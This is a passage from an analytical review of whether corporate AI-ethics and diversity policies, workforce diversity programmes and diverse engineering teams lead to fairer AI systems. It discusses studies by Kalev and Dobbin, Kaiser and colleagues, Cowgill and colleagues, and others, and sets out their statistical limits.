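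Chi and colleagues also found that the documents left the hard choices to customers. Terms such as "sensitive features" let the customer decide which groups count. One reason for this is that Microsoft cannot know who is at risk everywhere its tools are used. It also avoided the legal term "protected attributes" to cover more situations than discrimination law does. But customers may know less about bias than the supplier, and may assume that a supplier with so much published guidance has dealt with the problem. Chi and colleagues call the companies "ethics allocators" because they claim the expertise but pass the responsibility to customers.

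The documents did not refer to the companies' wider diversity programmes or human rights work, apart from occasional mentions of Salesforce's corporate principle of equality. Engineers could therefore follow the guidance without consulting colleagues who knew about discrimination. But Chi and colleagues suggest that keeping AI ethics separate from legal compliance may give technical staff more freedom to go beyond what the law requires.

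This evidence covers only what the companies published. Staff in the AI and diversity teams may have worked together without the companies mentioning it publicly, and customer contracts may have assigned duties that blog posts did not. The study also cannot show whether the products treated anyone worse.

Some of the documents are also out of date. Google still displays the AI principles it published in 2018, with a note that it updated them on 4 February 2025. One of the seven objectives in the old version was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and it listed characteristics such as race, gender, income and disability (under the word "ability"). Google's *AI Principles* now have three headings, and unfair bias is not one of them. In the section on responsible development, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms. It also describes a four-phase process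 that runs from early research to monitoring after launch, and publishes a yearly progress report, so the shorter list does not mean that it tests less. Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation* gave 1 October 2026 as the service's retirement date. The study is best read as a record of how these companies wrote about diversity around 2020.

### When showing evidence pays better than fixing harm

Legitimacy is one reason to prefer paperwork to fixing bias, and cost can be another. In an invented example, fixing a biased model costs a vendor 10, and a regulator that catches the vendor with the bias unfixed fines it 40. A vendor that cares only about money fixes the model if the chance of being caught is more than 25%, because the expected fine is then more than 10. At 20%, the expected fine is 8, so leaving the bias in place is cheaper.

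Documents can make it cheaper for a vendor to leave a bias in place than to repair it. Suppose the repair costs 10 and the vendor has a 30% chance of being caught and fined 40. The expected fine is 12, so the vendor would rather pay for the repair. If a reassuring report costing 1 lowers the chance of being caught to 20%, the expected fine falls to 8. The report and the expected fine then total 9, so the vendor buys the report and leaves the bias in place.

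Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, develop a fuller version of this reasoning as a game. It has three parties.

| Party | What it chooses | What it gains | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How auditable the system is (*t*) and how much to reduce harm (*e*) | The value of the sale | The cost of both choices, plus expected penalties |
| Deployer, such as a bank | Whether to adopt the system, and how closely to monitor it (*m*) | The value of using it | Integration, monitoring and any harm it cannot recover |
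| Regulator | Nothing; it applies a fixed rule | – | – |

The vendor moves first. The deployer then adopts the system if its auditability reaches a minimum, the procurement floor, and decides how much to monitor. Harm may follow, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence. The main quantities are:

**chance of harm = θ − *e*, or zero if *e* exceeds θ**

**chance of evidence: *p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*)**

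**vendor's expected penalty = λ*F* × chance of harm × (*p* + Δ)**

Here θ is the risk before any mitigation, α and β set how much auditability and monitoring help produce evidence, λ*F* is the scale of the penalty, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits.

Switching costs give deployers less reason to monitor AI products for harm. A bank that has built its hiring process around one product cannot credibly threaten to switch vendors, so evidence of harm is less useful to it. With less monitoring, less evidence comes to light, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm.

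The vendor sets auditability exactly at the procurement floor. Going higher would cost money and make penalties more likely without winning another sale. Burnat and Davidson speak of proxy compliance when the vendor meets this floor but reduces harm by less than would be best for society. Without independent audits, it arises if switching costs are high enough and

**(λ*F* / *k*) × (1 − exp(−α × floor)) < socially best mitigation**

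where *k* sets how steeply the cost of mitigation rises. The left-hand side is the mitigation the vendor would choose if the deployer did no monitoring at all.

In the numerical example, the initial risk is 0.6, the floor is 0.2 and the other basic parameters equal 1. The left-hand side is then 0.18, far below the best level of 0.6.

| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
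| High switching costs, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching costs, strong independent audit | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson call these numbers illustrative, not calibrated, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts for a real market. If switching cost nothing, the model would still give a 21% chance of harm. An audit exposure of about 0.42, less than half the value in the last row, would eliminate the harm however high the switching costs were. So would a penalty a little over three times as large as the one assumed here. In this example, the vendor's behaviour depends mainly on the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, as in the simple case above.

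In the model, raising the minimum documentation that buyers require makes evidence easier to find and leads the vendor to reduce harm further. This assumes that the required documents help somebody detect problems. If buyers required only policy statements, a vendor could win the sale without making detection more likely. Burnat and Davidson warn that ceremonial audits would also add little.

Some of the game's assumptions are hard to accept. The deployer can see exactly how much the vendor has done to reduce harm, yet bases its purchase on auditability alone. A real bank usually cannot see how much the vendor has done, and might care if it could. The game also has only one vendor and one round, so it leaves out reputation, which gives a firm that hopes to sell to the same hospitals for ten years a reason to fix its model. Burnat and Davidson do derive a testable prediction. As switching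 becomes harder, documentation should stay level while monitoring and mitigation fall. They suggest looking for this pattern in credit scoring and public-sector hiring.

### The hypothesis that more rules mean less control

In Burnat and Davidson's model, stronger outside scrutiny always leads the vendor to reduce harm until none is left. By contrast, Frimpong hypothesises that, where AI is complex, regulatory pressure can give an organisation more visible governance but less actual control over its systems. This "governance inversion" goes further than decoupling because the paperwork itself weakens control.

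Frimpong proposes four mechanisms. New duties spread authority across compliance, legal, risk and technical teams until nobody is clearly responsible for a decision. Organisations add committees and ethics frameworks with no veto power. They rely on outside vendors but remain answerable for systems they cannot inspect. Layers of approval slow the response when something goes wrong. With an AI lending system, for example, the technology team runs the infrastructure, compliance interprets the rules, lawyers handle liability and a data team oversees the datasets. If the system began rejecting older applicants unusually often, each team might wait for another to act.

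Frimpong presents this as theory-building and has not tested it. The paper offers six exploratory propositions, with signs to look for, such as overlapping committees, unclear veto rights and slow escalation.

There are reasons to doubt Frimpong's inversion argument. Companies rent AI from vendors because building it is expensive, and many would do so without regulation. Spreading authority can also increase control over harm, if a lawyer and a risk officer can each stop a release that only the product manager could stop before. And much of the evidence Frimpong cites, such as findings that AI governance roles are mostly advisory, would look the same under ordinary decoupling. To distinguish inversion from decoupling, a researcher could measure how long firms take to withdraw a faulty model before and after a new law applies to them, and compare the change with that in similar firms outside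 the law's scope. Under inversion, the regulated firms would become slower.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A policy could still work more directly, by changing how its readers think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. Their participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

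Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios on topics such as collecting user data, honesty with customers and software that cheats an emissions test. For each scenario, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

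The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals. There was still no significant difference when the researchers counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a given scenario only if the gap was about 27 percentage points, before any correction for testing 11 scenarios. In the scenario on the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the first of the two actions. A real 12-point difference would matter to an employer, but it could not be distinguished from chance in a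 sample this small. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues also note that they recorded intentions, not behaviour, and that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect.

A concrete example may have more influence than a list of principles. When asked about news stories, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, however, so other differences between the two groups may explain the result.

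None of the scenarios involved a diversity policy, and no manager in the experiment checked whether anyone obeyed the code. The result is therefore relevant to policies that staff read once and nobody enforces. It is less relevant to a rule that blocks a release until a subgroup test is complete, because such a rule does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

### How a symbolic policy can gain force

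Defenders of written policies argue that employees can hold a company to its policy even if the company published it for show. According to earlier work on business ethics cited by McNamara and colleagues, one benefit of a code is that it gives employees a reason to decline unethical tasks. Similarly, an engineer who is worried about a model has a stronger case for testing it for age bias if she can quote her employer's promise to do so.

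There is little evidence for this reply. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with ethics workers and portrays them as trying to put their companies' public commitments into practice. In *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) studied a European telecommunications company over three years. The company had created new governance roles and an ethical council, and it regarded a platform for developing AI as a key part of its governance. They found that use of the platform often differed from what the company intended, an ordinary case of decoupling. An ethical council could give employees somewhere to invoke a neglected rule, but its existence does not show that anyone has done so.

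The interviews make the reply plausible, but they do not show how often it holds or what would have happened without the written policies. The same determined employees might have pressed for the same tests anyway. The record of American federal contractors suggests that outside inspection may do more than a policy's wording to keep the policy in use.

Google's AI principles illustrate both the reply and its weakness, although the dispute was about weapons, not diversity. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) says the company published them apparently in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, a US defence project. Staff pressure seems to have produced a written promise that later employees could quote, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google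 axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported, so employees who objected to a weapons contract could no longer point to a published commitment.

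## Whether diversity policies change who is hired and promoted

In many diversity policies, organisations promise to recruit more widely or promote more fairly. Sociologists have studied for decades, with good data, whether such promises change a workforce. They count managers in American workplaces in general, such as insurers, factories and shops. They do not measure AI systems or the teams that build them, so their research can test only the first step from a policy to a fairer system, which is whether the policy changes the workforce.

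### Seven programmes in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They obtained each workplace's EEO-1 reports, the yearly counts of staff by sex, race and broad type of job that larger US employers had to file. They then asked a personnel manager at each workplace which diversity programmes it had used and in which years.

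They sorted seven programmes into three families. Some assign responsibility for diversity to a person or group, some try to reduce managers' bias, and some try to reduce the isolation of women and minority staff. For each group of managers they estimated a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

**log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = workplace constant + year constant + β × programme + controls**

Here *p* is the group's share of management jobs a year later, and "programme" is 1 in years when the workplace had the programme and 0 otherwise. The workplace constant accounts for anything about an employer that stays the same, such as a long-standing liberal culture, and the year constant accounts for national trends. The controls include size, lawsuits and the make-up of the local workforce. The estimate therefore comes from changes within workplaces, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in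 the odds that a manager belongs to the group.

| Family | Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Responsibility | Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Responsibility | Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Bias | Diversity training | – | −6% | – |
| Bias | Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
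| Isolation | Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Isolation | Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

A dash means the effect was not statistically significant. Each responsibility programme helped two or three of the groups and harmed none. Mentoring did no significant harm either, but it helped only Black women. Apart from affirmative action plans, which federal contractors had to write, the responsibility programmes were less common than diversity training. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces used diversity training, 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff.

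The percentage increases make the changes look larger than they are. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the committee raised Black women's share of management jobs from 1.4% to 1.8%, or about one more Black woman for every 250 managers. White women's share rose from 23% to 26%, a change colleagues might notice.

### Why assigning responsibility did best

Kalev and colleagues explain the result with the idea of decoupling. They argue that when all managers share responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, those with production quotas and budgets to meet will neglect it. A committee or full-time officer checks progress regularly and can ask why a department has promoted nobody. The researchers inferred this mechanism from the pattern of results and did not observe committees at work.

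Diversity programmes worked better for some groups in workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. Mentoring raised Black women's odds of being managers by about 35% in these workplaces, but had no significant effect on their odds elsewhere. Training and diversity ratings also worked better for white women where somebody was responsible, and networking did less harm to Black men. Each programme improved for only one group, however, so having a diversity committee did not make a weak programme effective for everyone.

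An affirmative action plan is a document, but federal rules also required contractors to name an official with authority and access to top management, and to compare their workforce with the labour market every year. Almost no employer met its written goals, according to earlier research that Kalev and colleagues cite, yet the plans still had modest positive effects. A written plan may do some good if it requires a named person to make this kind of comparison each year.

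Outside checks also mattered. Winning a federal contract, which brought an employer under the affirmative action rules, did not in itself increase diversity. The odds rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men after a government compliance review, and by 15% for white women after a discrimination lawsuit.

The main reason to doubt these findings is that employers chose their own programmes. A new chief executive might set up a committee and also promote more women for unrelated reasons, and the workplace constant would not control for that change. Kalev and colleagues repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme, added variables for the two or three years before adoption, and found similar results. The data also group together everyone above first-line supervisor, so a woman running a small department counts the same as one running the company.

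### Controlling managers or involving them

*Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) examines why some personnel rules help and others backfire. It covers 816 workplaces over the same years and adds Hispanic and Asian managers to the analysis. The workplaces came from the same survey of 833 employers, so the study reanalyses largely the same evidence and is not an independent confirmation.

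They expected managers to resist rules that limit their discretion, and to support goals they had worked on themselves. The results mostly fit.

| Type of rule | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits discretion | Job tests for managers | Losses for six of seven under-represented groups |
| Limits discretion | Grievance procedures | Losses for six of seven |
| Limits discretion | Performance ratings | Losses for white women |
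| Involves managers | Recruiting drives aimed at women | Gains for six of seven |
| Involves managers | Recruiting drives aimed at minorities | Gains for Black men and Black women |
| Makes decisions visible | Posting vacancies internally | Gains for white and Hispanic women |
| Makes decisions visible | Written promotion ladders | Gains for Black men, Asian men and Asian women |

Recruiting drives aimed at women raised white women's share of management jobs from 22.0% to 24.3% in the average workplace. Special efforts to enrol minority staff in management training also involved managers, but had no detectable effect.

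Dobbin and colleagues could not observe resistance directly, so they cite case studies. In one, white managers at a meatpacking company in the 1950s told Black workers that they had failed tests nobody had marked. A simpler explanation for the losses is that the tests themselves favoured some groups. The researchers reply that the losses were similar across groups even though average scores differ a good deal. Asian men are an exception, since their loss was not statistically significant, but Asian women lost about as much as Black women.

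Monitoring, through either a federal contract or a diversity manager, reduced the harm that job tests did to diversity. In workplaces with neither, job tests reduced each of the seven groups' share of management jobs by between 10% and 17%. The losses disappeared in workplaces with a federal contract, and remained only for Black men and Black women in those with a diversity manager. The researchers tested 80 combinations of rule, monitor and group across the rules that limit discretion or make decisions visible. Monitoring significantly improved a rule's effect on diversity in 27 combinations and significantly worsened it in three. Chance alone would produce about four significant results, split between improvements and declines.

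A rule that blocks the release of an AI system until someone has tested it on different groups also limits discretion. Product managers might resent the rule and look for ways around it, as hiring managers seem to have done with job tests, and a monitor might help there too. This is an analogy from personnel departments, as none of these studies looked at software releases.

### "Paper" policies

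*How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2023) uses data on more than 800 firms over three decades and concludes that "paper" policies often have adverse effects. These policies, which include diversity statements and written guidelines for hiring, promotion and dismissal, only set out principles and are the programmes closest to a published diversity policy. The paper describes manager-led recruitment and mentoring, and diversity task forces, as hugely effective.

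The word "hugely" is hard to reconcile with the 2006 study, which described even the best programmes as having modest effects. The finding about policies on paper fits that study better. In the 2006 data, each additional formal personnel policy was associated with about 1.5% lower odds for Black women and Black men, although the count also included practices such as performance evaluations and pay grades. The two sociologists extended their data to 2015 for a 2022 book, and in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Getting to Diversity* they again describe symbolic policies as ineffective or liable to backfire.

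Other researchers have also found weak results from training, which many policies promise. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a 2022 review that found small effects or none, and a large field experiment in which training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination. They add that psychologists carefully designed the programmes in these studies, so ordinary corporate training may be less effective.

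National figures give little sign that decades of corporate diversity programmes greatly changed who becomes a manager. According to Kalev and Dobbin, 6% of Black men working in corporate America were managers in both 1985 and 2018. For white men, the figure stayed at 16%. The programmes may still have helped, since the numbers could have fallen without them.

### When a policy makes discrimination harder to see

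A policy that leaves the workforce unchanged could still influence how people judge the employer. Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Presumed Fair*. In the first five, they randomly assigned participants to read about either a company with some sign of commitment to diversity or an otherwise similar company without one. In the sixth, people with management experience listed what their own employer did for diversity or, in the comparison group, for the environment. Both groups then imagined that a colleague had made a discrimination claim and judged it.

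| Participants | Sign of commitment | What they rated | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 white adults | Diversity statement | Company is fair to minorities (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.33 |
| 66 white men | Training on women's success | Would side with women who sued (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 white male students | Diversity statement and training | Sex discrimination occurred (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
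| 55 white men | Award from a magazine for working mothers | Women's claim is valid (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 white adults | Diversity statement | Black employee's claim is valid (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 white people with management experience | Own employer's diversity efforts | Black employee's claim is valid (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

In the second experiment, participants saw 20 male and 20 female applicants with identical qualifications, and then a shortlist of seven men and three women. Women were shortlisted at 43% of the men's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. Men who had read about training for "women's success" still rated the company as fairer to women, and were less willing to support a lawsuit. In the third experiment, women earned 81% of what equally qualified men did. Both groups remembered the pay gap correctly. Those who had read about diversity efforts leaned towards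 calling it discrimination, but were less sure than the others.

The first experiment gives weaker support than its headline result suggests. Among participants who learned that the company had promoted 28% of its white staff and 10% of its minority staff, the diversity statement made no statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore does not establish that a statement makes people overlook inequality they can see.

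Most of the samples were also small. An experiment with 39 participants would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. When several small experiments all succeed, the published effects are often larger than the real ones. Several results in these six experiments only just reached or narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Independent replications of *Presumed Fair* would help. FORRT's open database of replication attempts lists none on its *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* page, though the database may be incomplete. It does list two replications of related studies on how people read signals of diversity. The replication of a 2008 study of Black Americans' trust in institutions failed, while that of a 2022 study of companies that exaggerate their diversity succeeded.

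Follow-up studies by overlapping teams have found similar effects. In three experiments reported in *It's Fair for Us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found that women, too, judged a company to be fairer to women when it had diversity training or a diversity award. In the third experiment, the effect was stronger among women who held "benevolent" sexist beliefs than among those who rejected them. In a study of 135 white and Latino participants, diversity awards swayed Latino participants who thought society was just, but generally had no effect on those who did not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*.

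The experiments measured opinions about invented or distant cases, and none involved an algorithm. Real judges may behave similarly. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions over 35 years, which found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of diversity programmes as evidence of compliance. If clients and regulators react the same way to an AI company's diversity policy, they would look less closely at the system, and a policy that only documents compliance could then do harm as well as fail to help.

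### The withdrawal since January 2025

Several large American technology companies have since dropped programmes of this kind. On 10 January 2025 Meta told its staff it was ending its main diversity programmes, citing a changing legal and policy landscape. Eleven days later President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14173, "Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity". In February Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups, and mentioned its obligations as a federal contractor. Other companies resisted, including Apple, which opposed a shareholder proposal to end its diversity programmes. Its shareholders voted the proposal down, also in February.

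The order requires federal contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. A false certification can expose a company to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The order also directed government agencies to identify large companies and other organisations for possible investigation. It revoked the 1965 order behind the affirmative action rules for contractors, which removed a form of monitoring. Dobbin and colleagues had found that this monitoring made other personnel rules work better.

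By late 2026 the retreat from diversity policies had spread well beyond technology. Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules. HR can't ignore the fallout* (2026) reports that most of the country's biggest companies have made major changes to explicit diversity requirements. Olson's *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* (2026) describes the EEOC's vote in July to scrap the yearly workforce reports it had collected since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports risk pushing companies to justify discrimination in the name of diversity. The studies by Kalev, Dobbin and their co-authors depended on these reports, and without them researchers will struggle to find out how the retreat affected workforces.

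Companies that abandoned a commitment within weeks of a change of government may never have held it very firmly. The timing suggests that outside incentives mattered, especially at Meta, which acted before the order existed. The companies do not seem to have gained much with investors. Colvin (2026), in *Companies that roll back DEI don’t perform better financially, study says*, quotes a public policy scholar who says large corporations "appear to have folded under pressure for no financial gain". Companies that kept their programmes saw no detectable reaction from investors or shoppers, according to CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them*. But a company that avoids an investigation or keeps a federal contract benefits in a way that its share price may not reflect.

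Legal risk can also end a programme that worked. Hiring targets and recruiting drives aimed at women or minorities are easier to challenge in court than a general statement of values. Recruiting drives were among the more effective measures in the 2015 study, but a cautious lawyer might advise a company to drop them and keep the statement. The withdrawal is therefore evidence of what companies were willing to defend, but weak evidence of which programmes had been effective. Some companies may also have continued a programme under a new name, or stopped the work without dropping the name.

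The older studies' findings on starting diversity programmes do not show what happens when programmes end, because women promoted as a result of a recruiting drive do not lose their jobs when it stops. Employers in the 2006 sample also rarely ended a programme, so the researchers had little chance to see whether gains disappear afterwards.

None of this research compares the fairness of a company's AI systems before and after it withdrew a diversity programme. The studies of the withdrawals look at finances and formal requirements. The comparison would be difficult even with a company's internal test results, because AI companies have replaced their models several times since January 2025, and separate federal action on unequal effects and AI outputs may have changed what they test. A useful study would track teams that lost their diversity staff or recruiting programmes and teams at the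 same company that kept them.

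## Whether more diverse teams build fairer systems

Recruiting a more diverse team makes an AI system fairer only if the new people build it differently. Most AI practitioners expect that they will, but few researchers have tested whether they do.

Werder, Cao and colleagues argue in the opinion article *Empower Diversity in AI Development* that developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements and may build them into an AI system. They recommend that a team mirror the people its system will affect. If they are right, a mixed team should make fewer shared mistakes, even if women and minority engineers working alone write no fairer code than anyone else. A large experiment has measured both shared mistakes and differences between individual engineers.

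### An experiment with about 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The test scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew how well each person had actually done.

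Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as a graded assignment. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other 60 were freelancers, who averaged nearly four years' experience. (The researchers describe the freelancers as 20% of the sample, although 60 out of 400 is 15%.) Women made up 29% of the engineers, and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

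The researchers divided the engineers into four groups at random.

| Group | Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Skewed | None | – |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias |
| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because predictions varied less |
| Guidance | Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

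In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience", containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on such data will tend to underrate women. The researchers evaluated all the programs on a representative population, because companies often train a model on whatever data they have and then use it on everyone.

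Engineers also had different incentives to be accurate. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned students a higher or lower pass mark, and a larger or smaller amount of extra credit for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers checked for discrimination directly by having the programs score candidates who were identical except for their sex.

Skewed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped directly and also led engineers to work longer and respond more strongly to the incentives. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

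The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased programs than their colleagues. They measured implicit bias with a psychological test of associations between gender and careers. The news site VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings at first and later corrected its headline and article, although the web address still contains the words "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias".

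The reminder mainly reduced variance in the programs' predictions rather than bias. A program is biased against women if, for example, its predictions for them are 10 points too low on average. If its predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average, it has variance but no bias. A company that sends its engineers a memo about algorithmic bias might therefore get more accurate models that still underrate women about as much as before.

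Most engineers who received the technical paper did not follow its advice. Those who understood it reduced bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with. To rely on such guidance, a company would need to check that its engineers can apply it.

### How much weight the null result can bear

The experiment is less precise than its 8.2 million predictions suggest, because a comparison between men and women engineers depends on the number of engineers. With about 116 women and 284 men, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small. With only about 20 Black or Latino engineers, the difference would have to be more than twice as large for the same chance of detection. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that women do not write much less biased programs than men, but weak evidence about Black and Latino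 engineers.

The researchers could assign data and reminders at random, but not sex or ethnicity. If the women in the bootcamp had less programming experience than the men, for example, that could have hidden the fact that they were more alert to bias. The sample also contains few experienced professionals, although Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned to recruit 200 freelancers.

The four-page summary of the experiment gives only one effect size, the one-third share, and refers readers to a longer working paper for the full results. In a CV updated in May, Cowgill (2026) lists a 2020 conference version and no later version, so the study does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

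### What a mixed pair gains from averaging

Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's program worked better than averaging those from two men's programs, although neither men's nor women's programs were more accurate alone. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions did little to cancel those errors out.

Suppose two engineers' programs have random errors with the same variance, σ², and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The variance of their average is:

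**(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²) / 4 = σ² × (1 + *r*) / 2**

If *r* is 1, the two programs make identical errors and averaging does not reduce the variance. If *r* is 0, averaging halves it. Suppose, as an invented example, that *r* is 0.8 for two similar engineers and 0.4 for two different ones. Averaging then reduces the variance to 0.9 times that of a single program for the similar pair, and to 0.7 times for the mixed pair.

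Adding more similar engineers cannot close this gap. The average error of *n* engineers has a variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, which never falls below *r*σ². With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand engineers would leave more than 80% of the variance, so the mixed pair would still do better.

Averaging does not remove a bias that both programs share. Suppose both underrate women by 10 points because they learned from the same skewed data, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error for women is the bias squared plus the variance.

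| Predictions | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Average of two similar engineers (*r* = 0.8) | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Average of two different engineers (*r* = 0.4) | 100 | 280 | 380 |

The mixed pair is clearly the most accurate, but it still underrates women by 10 points. Averaging changes the bias only when the two programs' biases differ. If one underrates women by 10 points and the other by 4, their average underrates them by 7, which is less biased than the first program but more biased than the second.

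More accurate predictions still matter, since a good applicant can miss out on an interview because of a random error. But development teams often build one model together instead of averaging the predictions of several. Discussion might bring out what each member knows or lead everyone to the same mistake. The experiment cannot show which is more likely, because the engineers worked separately and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards.

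### Student pairs and a bank's loan system

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied people working together at an earlier stage, when a team decides what to build. They asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to choose features for a fictional bank's AI loan-approval system.

Each pair spent about an hour rating 24 possible features from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build immediately). Eight features promoted fairness, such as considering other evidence for customers with little credit history. Eight put fairness at risk, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. The other eight were neutral. Three reviewers had agreed beforehand on these categories, which the students did not know about.

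The researchers then compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQ with 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | With an LGBTQ student | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting features rated 4 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rated 1 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness score (the two rows above added together) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors (fairness-promoting features rated 1, or risky ones rated 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

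The pairs with an LGBTQ student scored higher on fairness only because they rejected more risky features. They gave top priority to fewer features that promoted fairness than the other pairs did. A bank that followed their ratings might avoid singling out poor neighbourhoods but be slower to help people without a credit history.

Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small, although they describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant". The difference in rejected features, the largest in the table, would probably not have been significant either. It would reach the usual threshold only if the standard deviation within each group were below about 1.2 features, but random variation alone would produce one of 1.4 if every pair had the same 59% chance of rejecting each risky feature.

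The published averages also contain two small mistakes. Each pair rated 16 non-neutral features, so its counts of high, middle and low ratings for them should add up to 16. The averages add up to 15.92 for the pairs with an LGBTQ student and 16.08 for the others, which is one rating too few across the first group and one too many across the second. If both mistakes are in the error counts, the correct figures are 2.23 and 2.21, and the first group's small advantage disappears.

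The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their sexual orientation afterwards, on anonymous forms. This protected the students' privacy but weakens the comparison. The forms also asked about gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background, and differences in these might explain the results. The researchers chose to analyse sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. A pair of two LGBTQ students also counted as diverse, so the study compares pairs with and without an LGBTQ member rather than mixed pairs with uniform ones.

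The students' explanations also overlapped between the groups. Magalhães and colleagues describe the pairs with an LGBTQ student as more concerned with inclusion and the others as more pragmatic, but one pair with an LGBTQ student mentioned reducing the bank's risks and increasing its profit, and one heterosexual pair mentioned respecting human rights.

The results do not justify the paper's title. The students built no software, the differences were small and went in both directions, and the design could not show that diversity caused them. The study does suggest a hypothesis that a larger experiment could test, which is that people who have experienced discrimination are quicker to reject a harmful feature.

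### What people on diverse teams report

Professionals describe more specific benefits. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, gathered accounts from 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included facial recognition for a cosmetics company and real-time sign language translation. Two of the three authors also worked on the student experiment, so the two studies are not independent.

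Participants recalled that a deaf colleague had made the team rethink its assumptions about how people would use the product. One said that having this colleague on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another said the team had revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin. Others said mixed teams were more likely to question designs that treated men's experience as the default.

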